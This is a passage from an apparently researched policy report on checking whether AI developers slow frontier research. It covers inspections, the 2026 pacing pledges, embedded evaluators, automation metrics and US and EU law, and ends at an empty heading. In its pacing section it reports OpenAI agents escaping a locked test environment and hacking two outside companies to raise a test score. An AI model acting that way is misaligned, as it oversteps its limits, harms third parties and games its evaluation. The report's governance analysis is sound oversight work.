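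Scher wants governments to sponsor research into better lie detection. Baker and colleagues agree that it could make interviews much more reliable but do not recommend developing it, because governments could abuse it. Their caution seems justified, since a government could use the same technology on dissidents and journalists.

### Intelligence agencies and public sources

Intelligence agencies can look for a project without its government's consent. They could intercept communications, recruit informants, or search financial records for unexplained hiring and rentals of AI chips. Baker and colleagues would leave this work to national agencies, which have decades of experience and have often alerted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to nuclear violations. Countries without strong agencies could rely on rivalry between the great powers, since the United States and China would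 have good reason to watch each other.

Since the 1970s, arms control treaties from SALT I to New START have allowed each side to monitor the other with its own technical means, such as satellites, and have forbidden interference with that monitoring. Satellites are less helpful for AI. Infrared images might reveal a large data centre by its heat, but a government could put one underground or disguise it as another kind of facility. Baker and colleagues point out that unusual hiding places can create new witnesses. For example, few companies know how to build a data centre under water, and their employees might talk.

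Public sources are more useful against people who break the rules openly than against those who hide their work. The IAEA routinely collects scientific publications to look for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and inspectors could read AI papers and public code in the same way. Some researchers might publish forbidden results out of conviction. Others might give themselves away when they stop publishing. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and inferred that they were working on a bomb.

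When researchers in a large field stop publishing, however, it is weak evidence that they have joined a secret project. If inspectors tracked 20,000 researchers and 2% stopped publishing each year for ordinary reasons such as illness or a change of career, a secret team of 20 would be hidden among 400 innocent people.

Scher also proposes sting operations, in which agents pretend to recruit for a secret project, or offer to buy computing time for one, to see who accepts. Police forces use stings against drug dealers and would-be terrorists. Between rival powers, a sting could backfire because the other side might mistake the invented project for a real one. In the late 1960s the United States secretly fed the Soviet Union false hints that it had a hidden biological weapons programme. Historians quoted by the Federation of American Scientists call this "a horrendous mistake" that may have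 strengthened the Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating. However, CISSM notes that none of the available Politburo documents mentions the deception.

### Inspections at short notice

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of any facility in any other member state at short notice, and the host may not refuse. Scher proposes a similar power to search buildings, files and computers for restricted AI research. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might have to approve each search. This would make it harder for local officials to protect their own laboratories or for foreign officials to harass a rival.

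No state has ever used its right to a challenge inspection, so there is no record of how a government would react to one. The visits to Russia offer some indirect evidence, but it is discouraging. The 1992 agreement set a notice period of 24 hours, but transport difficulties meant that the visitors sometimes announced a Monday visit on the Friday before. Kelly writes that the Russian facilities, all state-run, had clearly prepared. He thinks the private companies that the Russians visited in return were more genuinely surprised.

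Evidence is also much harder to remove from a biological weapons factory than from an AI laboratory. One plant in Kazakhstan had 20,000-litre fermenters, which were too large to remove over a weekend. An AI team could encrypt or delete its code within minutes and claim that its chips had been running a chatbot. Inspectors might still find notes, old copies or experiment logs, because researchers need records of what they have tried. Inspectors could also question staff about anything missing.

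Inspectors most need to know where to look. The 1991 visitors chose the four institutes because Pasechnik knew them well and could describe their work. Kelly found that intelligence was the only basis for judging officials' explanations. Inspections therefore serve mainly to confirm and investigate what an informant or an intelligence agency has already reported.

### A few researchers with a few chips

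The amount of monitoring needed depends on how many people could contribute to a covert project. Scher's estimates range from thousands, counting only the technical staff of frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting all software engineers and all employees of AI chip companies. He considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate, and MIRI uses a similar figure to argue that inspectors could verify a research ban.

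The size of the inspectorate depends on how many people it must interview. If a team of interviewers can see two people a day for 200 days a year, 13 teams could interview 5,000 researchers annually and 125 teams could interview 50,000, but 20 million people would require 50,000 teams. The estimate of tens of thousands covers only the people who work on today's methods. A new approach to AI might come from a mathematician or neuroscientist whom nobody had thought to interview, and universities train more people with the relevant skills every year.

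Hidden chips would be just as hard to find. Barnett's list of innovations suggests that a covert team could do a good deal of useful research with eight H100s. Scher calls a cluster of that size effectively undetectable and knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters worldwide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than searching for secret data centres. But Barnett warns that smuggled chips may leave no records for financial investigators to follow, and that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips.

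Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, particularly if AI systems learn to do research before an agreement begins. At present a covert project needs both experts and chips, so inspectors could detect it through either. With capable automated researchers it would need only chips, so tracking chips would matter more than watching people. The project might need many more chips, however, to run the researchers as well as the experiments, and a larger cluster is easier to find.

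For now, these methods are much better at finding a project the size of Gemini than a team of 20 with a few servers. But such a team would have to acquire thousands of chips in secret to turn its discoveries into a frontier model without submitting them to code review, and that would require more people and more suppliers.

### Risks to civil liberties

A system for finding secret research would have to watch many innocent people. Scher warns that governments could use it for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that careless surveillance could leak secrets. He considers whistleblower programmes the least intrusive method, since they mostly involve listening to people who choose to speak. Interception of private messages, financial surveillance and compulsory lie detection are far more dangerous in a state whose courts cannot restrain its security services.

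The usual safeguard against intrusion is to limit what inspectors may look at. Baker and colleagues, for example, leave smaller projects out of their scheme. A research ban could not make that exception, because the experiments it forbids may need only a few chips. Inspectors would therefore have to look at university groups, small companies and possibly individuals at home.

An agreement could reduce the danger by requiring a judge to approve searches, limiting interviews to published questions and deleting information about people once inspectors had cleared them. It could also start with the few thousand technical staff at frontier companies, whose employers already restrict what they may disclose. These limits would protect most scientists, but a government planning a covert project could learn from them which people and places inspectors were least likely to examine.

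## The developers' 2026 pledges to pace AI research

The inspections described so far depend on governments that have not agreed to them. In 2026 the leading developers began to propose limits of their own. They call this pacing, which means limiting the speed of frontier AI development, especially research that AI systems carry out themselves.

The idea of pacing AI research gained momentum after OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare for new capabilities.

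### What the employees asked for

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the speed of automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives and wanted these tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary. The signatories did not ask for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no company or country could slow down alone.

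The copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on 28 July in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The total later passed 1,300. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter almost at once, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). OpenAI's endorsement placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". The letter set no limits on developers and asked the government to act, so neither company had to change anything it was doing.

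### Amodei's three steps

Anthropic's chief executive went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models (Amodei, 2026). He thought progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months, agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to make AI systems more reliable.

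He proposed three steps. First, each company would let a team of outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, check its safety practices and training processes, with continuing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

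Under Amodei's definition of pacing, companies continue to train models but take enough time to make them safe, and evaluators confirm that they have done so. The definition sets no maximum speed. A company that doubled its training efficiency every month could say it was pacing itself if its safety work kept up, and an evaluator would have no figure to compare that rate with.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman replied that he agreed and that OpenAI would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect the public from some misuse, but it would also leave outsiders with fewer models to test while the companies used their best systems privately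 to do more research.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into principles for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called for compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI systems without people in charge), and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limits come closest to restricting algorithmic progress. To enforce them, a government would need to know how fast a company's methods were improving, which no outsider can currently measure.

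### What embedded evaluators can see

Anthropic has begun to carry out its pledge. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

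Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. These terms are better for the evaluators than earlier ones might have been. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets.

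Other evaluators have less freedom than METR. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, in the lowest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. SecureBio had already published a pilot review of one risk report, and in October it was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the next report. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, was also preparing to test models.

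The ban on seeing architecture could keep evaluators from finding a major secret improvement. The Transformer, a change of architecture, produced much of the past decade's gain in training efficiency. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears that evaluators who also work for competitors might leak such designs. The company says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when the question is important enough, but an evaluator who doesn't know that a new architecture exists has no reason to ask for it.

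Changes to training data or post-training are easier for METR to notice, since its team can look at how Anthropic trains its models. But if the team learned of a trick that cut training costs fivefold, it would have little reason to report it unless it could connect the trick with a risk. METR's job is to assess safety practices and incidents, and a cheaper training run is neither unsafe in itself nor an incident. Anthropic considers information about compute and training too commercially sensitive to publish, so the details might well be redacted, though a government reading the report would perhaps learn that METR had objected.

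METR also keeps the team separate from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects. The separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but it makes it harder for anyone at METR to notice if one company uses far less compute than another to get the same result.

Six people can read only part of what a frontier company produces. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs compares them unfavourably with the large teams of examiners that regulators place inside big banks. He wants to treat the arrangement as a pilot and increase the number of evaluators as the models become more capable. John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomed it as exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both can be right, because METR can probably discover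 whether Anthropic follows a particular safety procedure but can't assure anyone that it has seen every experiment.

It is also difficult to ensure that evaluators are independent. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially, but it still chooses them. In October METR proposed that all developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about what evaluators could not see. Of these, private interviews would help most in finding hidden methods, because an engineer could mention a method that was not in any document the evaluators had read.

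### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its terms. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, to have an internal team check that this monitoring works, to bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and to put an independent committee of its board in charge of the whole system. The signatories will also meet to agree on standards, and accept that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later.

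The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Two companies could therefore hire different auditors, apply different tests and both claim success.

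None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. The monitoring is meant to catch models that hack other systems or help people make weapons. A company could discover a much cheaper training method, keep it secret and use it to build a well-behaved model without breaking any of its promises.

| Commitment | Could it expose a new training method? | Who could declare a breach? | What would follow? |
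|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | No | Nobody, because it sets no limits on developers | Nothing |
| Anthropic's access for METR | Perhaps, if the method isn't part of the architecture | METR, in a published finding | Public criticism |
| OpenAI's promise to match it | Depends on the access OpenAI gives | An evaluator with the right to publish | Public criticism |
| White House accord | Only by chance, during an audit of safety controls | The company's auditor or board committee | The committee must see that the company fixes the problem |

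METR's right to publish is the strongest of these checks, because it lets an outsider report a problem without the company's consent. Under the accord, an auditor's complaint goes to members of the company's own board.

### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists the safeguards the company must have in place as its models become more capable. It used to include a firmer pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Under the version Anthropic adopted in February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The news outlet Transformer covered the change in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), and Semafor gave the company's motive in the title of its report, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

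The argument for the change is that if one company stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead. Amodei's strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", depends on Anthropic's influence over its competitors. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. He believes the strategy works better for a leading company, but concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field.

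However, the new condition releases Anthropic from its promise when the race is closest, which is also when developers are under the most pressure to cut corners. If two companies with the same policy were level, each could cite the other as its reason to continue. The condition is also hard to check, because a competitor's unpublished training method could eliminate a lead Anthropic thought it had, or Anthropic could overestimate a rival and continue unnecessarily. Outsiders know even less about how far apart the companies are.

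In November, Amodei argued that a pause would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Only Anthropic can decide whether it believes that. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects to the underlying strategy. He argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to influence others, and that this encourages them to race too. He believes the safety standards at the "top" are still far too low, which would make the strategy a bad bargain.

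### How far AI already does the research

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures for how much of their research is done by AI. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

Even if the ratings are accurate, this is not a measure of speed. Suppose that Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, while the other 74% took as long as before. Research as a whole would go

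1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. At 90% the same calculation gives a tenfold increase. The real gain could be much smaller if people must check Claude's work, or if every project has to wait for chips.

OpenAI announced in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still choose what to work on. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the system's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention.

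The evidence for faster progress is mixed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reviewed it in August 2026. In one Anthropic project on an open problem in AI safety, the company's models improved performance by 97% in roughly the time two human researchers took to improve it by 23%. Anthropic's own tests also suggest that progress has sped up with its recent models. But as of August, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim that progress had been drastically faster since the summer. He may have seen improvements inside Anthropic that had not yet reached a model Epoch could test, but nobody outside the company can tell whether he did.

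In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed 14 metrics that would give a fuller picture. They particularly want to know about the oversight gap, the difference between how much supervision AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow this gap, because AI systems leave detailed logs and researchers who no longer write code have more time to check it. But it could also widen the gap, because fewer people would have to oversee a growing amount of work that they understand less well.

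Some of the metrics are easy to collect. A company already knows how many researchers it employs, how it divides its chips between tasks, and how much it spends on computing compared with staff. It could also keep a list of what its AI systems may do without permission. Other metrics take more work, such as counting incidents in which an AI system undermines its developers' controls, or rechecking old projects for errors that human reviewers missed. Chan and colleagues warn against relying on any single metric. If a company let AI make more of its important decisions while faults in AI-written work were increasing, the combination would be worrying even if neither trend was alarming alone.

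None of these metrics would describe a new training method, though a few could give indirect evidence of one. For example, a company's compute figures would change if it moved many of its chips from experiments to a large training run after a sudden internal advance. But Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive figures confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals, which would hide a single company whose methods had improved unusually fast. Outsiders can estimate headcounts and chip use from public sources, but they cannot check the other metrics.

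### The Institute for Progress plan

IFP considers "pacing" too vague to guide policy and proposes an if-then version. The government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips to other work, such as spreading existing AI through the economy, making automated research safer, or preparing society for its effects. Capabilities could still improve much faster than they do today.

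This approach postpones the most divisive question, because people who doubt that AI will ever do most research can accept a threshold they expect no company to reach. IFP doesn't think current automation justifies a slowdown. It leaves the thresholds to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, and recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and letting it place staff inside the companies.

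A threshold works only if someone can tell when a company has crossed it, so transparency comes first in the plan. IFP wants companies to publish how fast their internal models are improving and how much of that progress, measured in effective compute, comes from each source, including better algorithms, better data and distillation. This could be very useful for governing algorithmic progress, because a company that reported a fivefold gain from algorithms in one year would alert regulators that their compute thresholds were out of date without revealing how it achieved the gain.

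But IFP would leave this disclosure voluntary. It argues that the leading American and Chinese developers already know most of this information well, and that OpenAI described the training of its GPT-3 model in detail as recently as 2020. It makes an exception for cutting-edge breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about, which would probably include a secret training method important enough to change a threshold.

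IFP would limit legal duties to information about risk. Companies would have to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, report serious incidents, publish the principles they train their models to follow, and protect whistleblowers. Several bills in Congress would impose some of these requirements. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require reports on internal models that had shown, unprompted, that they could substantially speed up AI research. An official could learn from such a report that a company had a capable automated researcher, but not necessarily what it had discovered.

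The plan also includes a verification consortium led jointly by CAISI and the industry. It would build prototypes of monitoring technology, provide hardware for others to test their own, hold prize competitions, and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. These projects could solve some of the engineering problems that Baker and colleagues found in chip-based monitoring, but they would do less to identify a forbidden idea. IFP thinks the United States could already enforce rules at home through the threat of legal action, but that this might put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. The consortium is meant to make an international agreement possible.

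### Why restraint is costly

Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by breaking ranks, although both would do better if neither did. The following illustration shows how much one company might value each outcome:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, the company gains a point by racing. If both reason this way, both end up with 1 instead of 3.

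Verification can change the calculation without any fine. Suppose that both have promised to hold back, that one secretly continues, and that the other finds out in time with probability q and starts racing again. If V is the value of getting ahead undetected (4 in the table), the cheat can expect

V(1 − q) + q

This is less than the 3 points for honesty only if q is greater than (V − 3)/(V − 1). If V is 4, a one-in-three chance of detection is enough. If V is 10, the chance must be 78%. A company that expects the first automated researcher to give it a permanent advantage might put V far higher.

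Secret algorithmic improvements therefore particularly threaten such a promise because they are valuable and q is low. In the earlier example, a test of finished models had only a 16% chance of detecting a hidden twofold gain. Embedded evaluators could raise the chance of detection, but only if they can see the method and their warning reaches competitors.

### Antitrust law

Rival developers that wanted to agree on a common pace would also have to consider antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between American competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to improve products more slowly could look very much like one. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for allegedly conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the companies settled without admitting the allegation.

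A good motive might not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected the claim that competition itself was harmful. Courts could reject the same argument from AI companies that claimed competition made AI unsafe.

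Some cooperation carries less legal risk. Companies already exchange information about suspected distillation, and they can usually develop common safety tests. A company may also lawfully slow down on its own. The legal difficulty arises when each company slows down on condition that the others do, which is the only kind of restraint that solves the prisoner's dilemma. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Congress could exempt a particular agreement, or it could limit the pace of research by law, which would make an agreement unnecessary.

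Amodei still wants companies to begin on their own, because laws take time. In his September essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues that companies should set voluntary standards while Congress works, and that embedded evaluators would make the standards easier to trust. Exchanging research plans would itself be a legal risk for competitors, but an evaluator could make that unnecessary by telling each company only whether the others had kept to the standard.

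### The case against slowing down

The Trump administration has shown little interest in limiting the pace of AI research. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, praised the accord's audits but implied in September that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he pointed out that Meta had held back one of its own models. Delaying a release does not stop a company from using the model in its own research, so such delays may not make a common pace unnecessary.

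Delay also postpones the benefits of better AI, which could include faster economic growth and earlier discovery of treatments. Patients can't recover the time they lose waiting for a treatment. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, accepts this argument. He also thinks a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, so he combines it with strict controls on chip exports and stronger protection against the theft of models. Chinese officials might see that combination as an attempt to keep China behind, which would make the third step of his plan harder.

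Others doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen. IFP notes that a shortage of data could slow progress, and that gains in subjects like mathematics, where computers can check answers, may not carry over to messier work. Full automation might then only sustain the current rate of improvement. Epoch's results are consistent with this view, but they cover only models that Epoch can test, and a company's automated researchers would probably apply new methods to unreleased models first.

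## Graduated penalties: existing laws and a proposed self-regulatory body

A developer that broke its own pledge to slow down would face little more than public criticism. The European Union and California can already fine frontier developers that neglect certain duties, New York will be able to do so from January 2027, and Congress is considering much heavier penalties. Most of these rules apply only above a certain amount of computing power or once a company releases a model, so a company could often adopt a secret new method without breaking any of them.

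### European and state laws

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

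The Act deals with algorithmic progress more directly than American law does. Providers of such models must document their training methods and main design choices, and the Commission can request the documents. The Commission is also supposed to adjust the 10²⁵ threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, and it can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. If it used these powers well, it might learn of an important new method. But the Act doesn't forbid any method for being too efficient, and it applies mainly to models on the European market. It exempts research before release, so a company that used an unreleased model only to design its successor would probably have nothing to report.

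California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal models better. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from their own internal use of the models, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

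New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Its penalties are graduated, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but both sums are trivial for a company with revenue in the tens of billions.

Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. The bill provides for outside audits, and an auditor who reads a company's records might come across a new method without looking for one. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts three states that have enacted frontier safety laws, presumably including Illinois.

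Neither California nor New York requires a developer to tell the state about a more efficient training method. If a new method halved the compute needed to reach a given capability, from 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the training run would fall below California's threshold. A company that had already trained a larger model would still count as a frontier developer, but a new company that started with the better method would not. California's officials must review the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

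### The federal bills

Congress had passed none of its frontier AI bills by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious ones: the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that tests advanced models and can block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise what the Trump administration already does. ARI complains that the administration regularly prevents releases without specifying its criteria.

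The FRONTIER Act has the most developed procedure for emergencies. A developer that receives an emergency order can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Commerce Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The bill covers only developers that train models above 10²⁶ FLOP (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Trahan is now rewriting it, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Depending on their wording, these provisions could become the first American rule to reveal how fast a company's methods are improving.

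The AI Kill Switch Act would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security instead. According to MINT Research's summary of the bill, the department could slow a system by limiting its computing power, disable some of its capabilities, make the company return to an earlier version, or suspend the system or shut it down. However, the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore questions whether it would have covered the OpenAI breach that prompted it, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

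Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would start with prohibition, pausing the training of large models until a federal review system exists and permanently banning superintelligence.

| Bill | Stage in early December 2026 | Threshold | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In House committee, under revision | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP | $10 million per violation per day; wilful violations are crimes |
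| AI Kill Switch Act | In House committee | Over $100 million of training compute and $500 million in yearly revenue from the system | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| Sanders–Casar bill | In committee in both chambers | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP | 20 years in prison |

According to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026), Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill, again with criminal penalties, that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. The bill would come closer to restricting algorithmic progress itself, but a prosecutor would have to show that a system was improving itself and not just helping its programmers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that nobody has yet developed measures of recursive self-improvement or a profession of certified assessors to apply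 them.

President Trump opposes binding rules on AI. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes needed to bring it to a final vote, but that the 67 senators and 290 representatives needed to override a veto would be hard to find. However, the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

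### Models and methods that the rules miss

The government's actions in June 2026 show how easily a rule about released models can miss more capable unreleased ones. An executive order set up voluntary testing of models before developers share them with outside partners. Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because users had found ways around their safeguards. *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, points out that the restriction named only those two models. Anthropic's foreign employees could have kept using a more capable successor that the company had not announced. The institute estimates that in early 2026 undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones.

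One proposal is that companies give the government access to any model that matches or exceeds their own best, whatever its stage of development, or at least report regularly on what their internal models can do. A company could not avoid this rule by using less compute, because the rule depends on a model's capability. But the proposed test measures hacking ability, so it would miss a method that only made training cheaper.

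Developers can also improve a system without training a new model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, call these improvements "non-model gains" in *Position*. In one of their examples, a new way of combining many attempted answers let a small open model, Qwen3-4B, perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. A regulator who tested the small model at release would have underestimated it. They want governments to supervise companies and cloud services as well as individual models.

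ARI's proposal does more than the existing laws to track new methods. It treats internal use as deployment and requires the regulator to review its compute threshold regularly as algorithms improve. Developers would report every quarter on how far they had automated their research, including the share of compute that AI systems use for autonomous work and the share of that work that people check. They would have four business days to report a major change. The proposal would penalize knowingly false reports, but never a truthful disclosure by itself. This protection matters because a company that expects a fine for admitting a breakthrough has a strong reason to hide it.

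### A regulator run by the industry

Government officials may lack the expertise to write rules on training methods, and the developers who have it compete with one another. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) suggests copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms must belong to FINRA to trade securities. It has more than 3,000 member firms and a $1.3 billion budget, which the industry funds. The government's Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it and must approve its rules.

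Under Thomas's plan, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every large AI developer to join a similar self-regulatory body. He would build this body from the Frontier Model Forum, to which every major American developer except xAI belonged in April 2026. Congress could base membership on compute, revenue and spending on AI research. Research spending is a useful criterion for governing algorithmic progress because a company with very efficient methods might train below any compute threshold and still spend heavily on researchers. This criterion could also bring in Safe Superintelligence, a well-funded company that has never released a model.

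Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Researchers on loan from the companies would help write the rules for audits. Major rules would go through public comment and agency approval within months, while minor changes could take effect at once and the agency could suspend them later. This speed would be valuable because compute thresholds can go out of date quickly. If better methods cut the compute needed for a capability by a factor of three each year, a threshold will be nine times too high after two years, compared with about a third too high after three months.

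The body would examine its members, investigate suspected violations and impose penalties. FINRA can fine a firm, make it compensate customers, suspend it or expel it from the industry, and the firm can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts. An AI developer that skipped a required safety test could similarly face a fine or the suspension of its model. If the body protected a member, the agency could act on its own. Thomas argues that because the law would require membership, companies could agree on common standards without breaking antitrust law, and being careful would no longer put a company at a competitive disadvantage.

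Competitors' engineers could recognise a forbidden improvement in a company's code, but they are the people the company most wants to hide its methods from, and they may profit from accusing it. The self-regulatory body could reduce both problems by having engineers on loan from companies design the tests while its permanent staff read the confidential files.

FINRA's history gives some reason for caution. After a price-fixing scandal in 1994, the SEC required more public representatives on governing boards. The system later failed to catch Bernie Madoff's enormous fraud, after which FINRA created an office for whistleblowers. Thomas thinks that supervising perhaps a dozen AI companies would be easier than supervising thousands of brokers, though each company would have far more political influence. He worries less that established companies would use rules to keep out newcomers, because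 frontier models already cost billions and compliance would add little. But algorithmic progress lowers the cost of building models, and established members would have the most reason to exclude a newcomer with a cheaper method.

Thomas designed his plan to prevent disasters such as biological attacks, and most of the rules he suggests apply before a company releases a model. Congress would have to extend the self-regulatory body's authority to internal research before the body could control new training methods.

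### Ostrom's graduated sanctions

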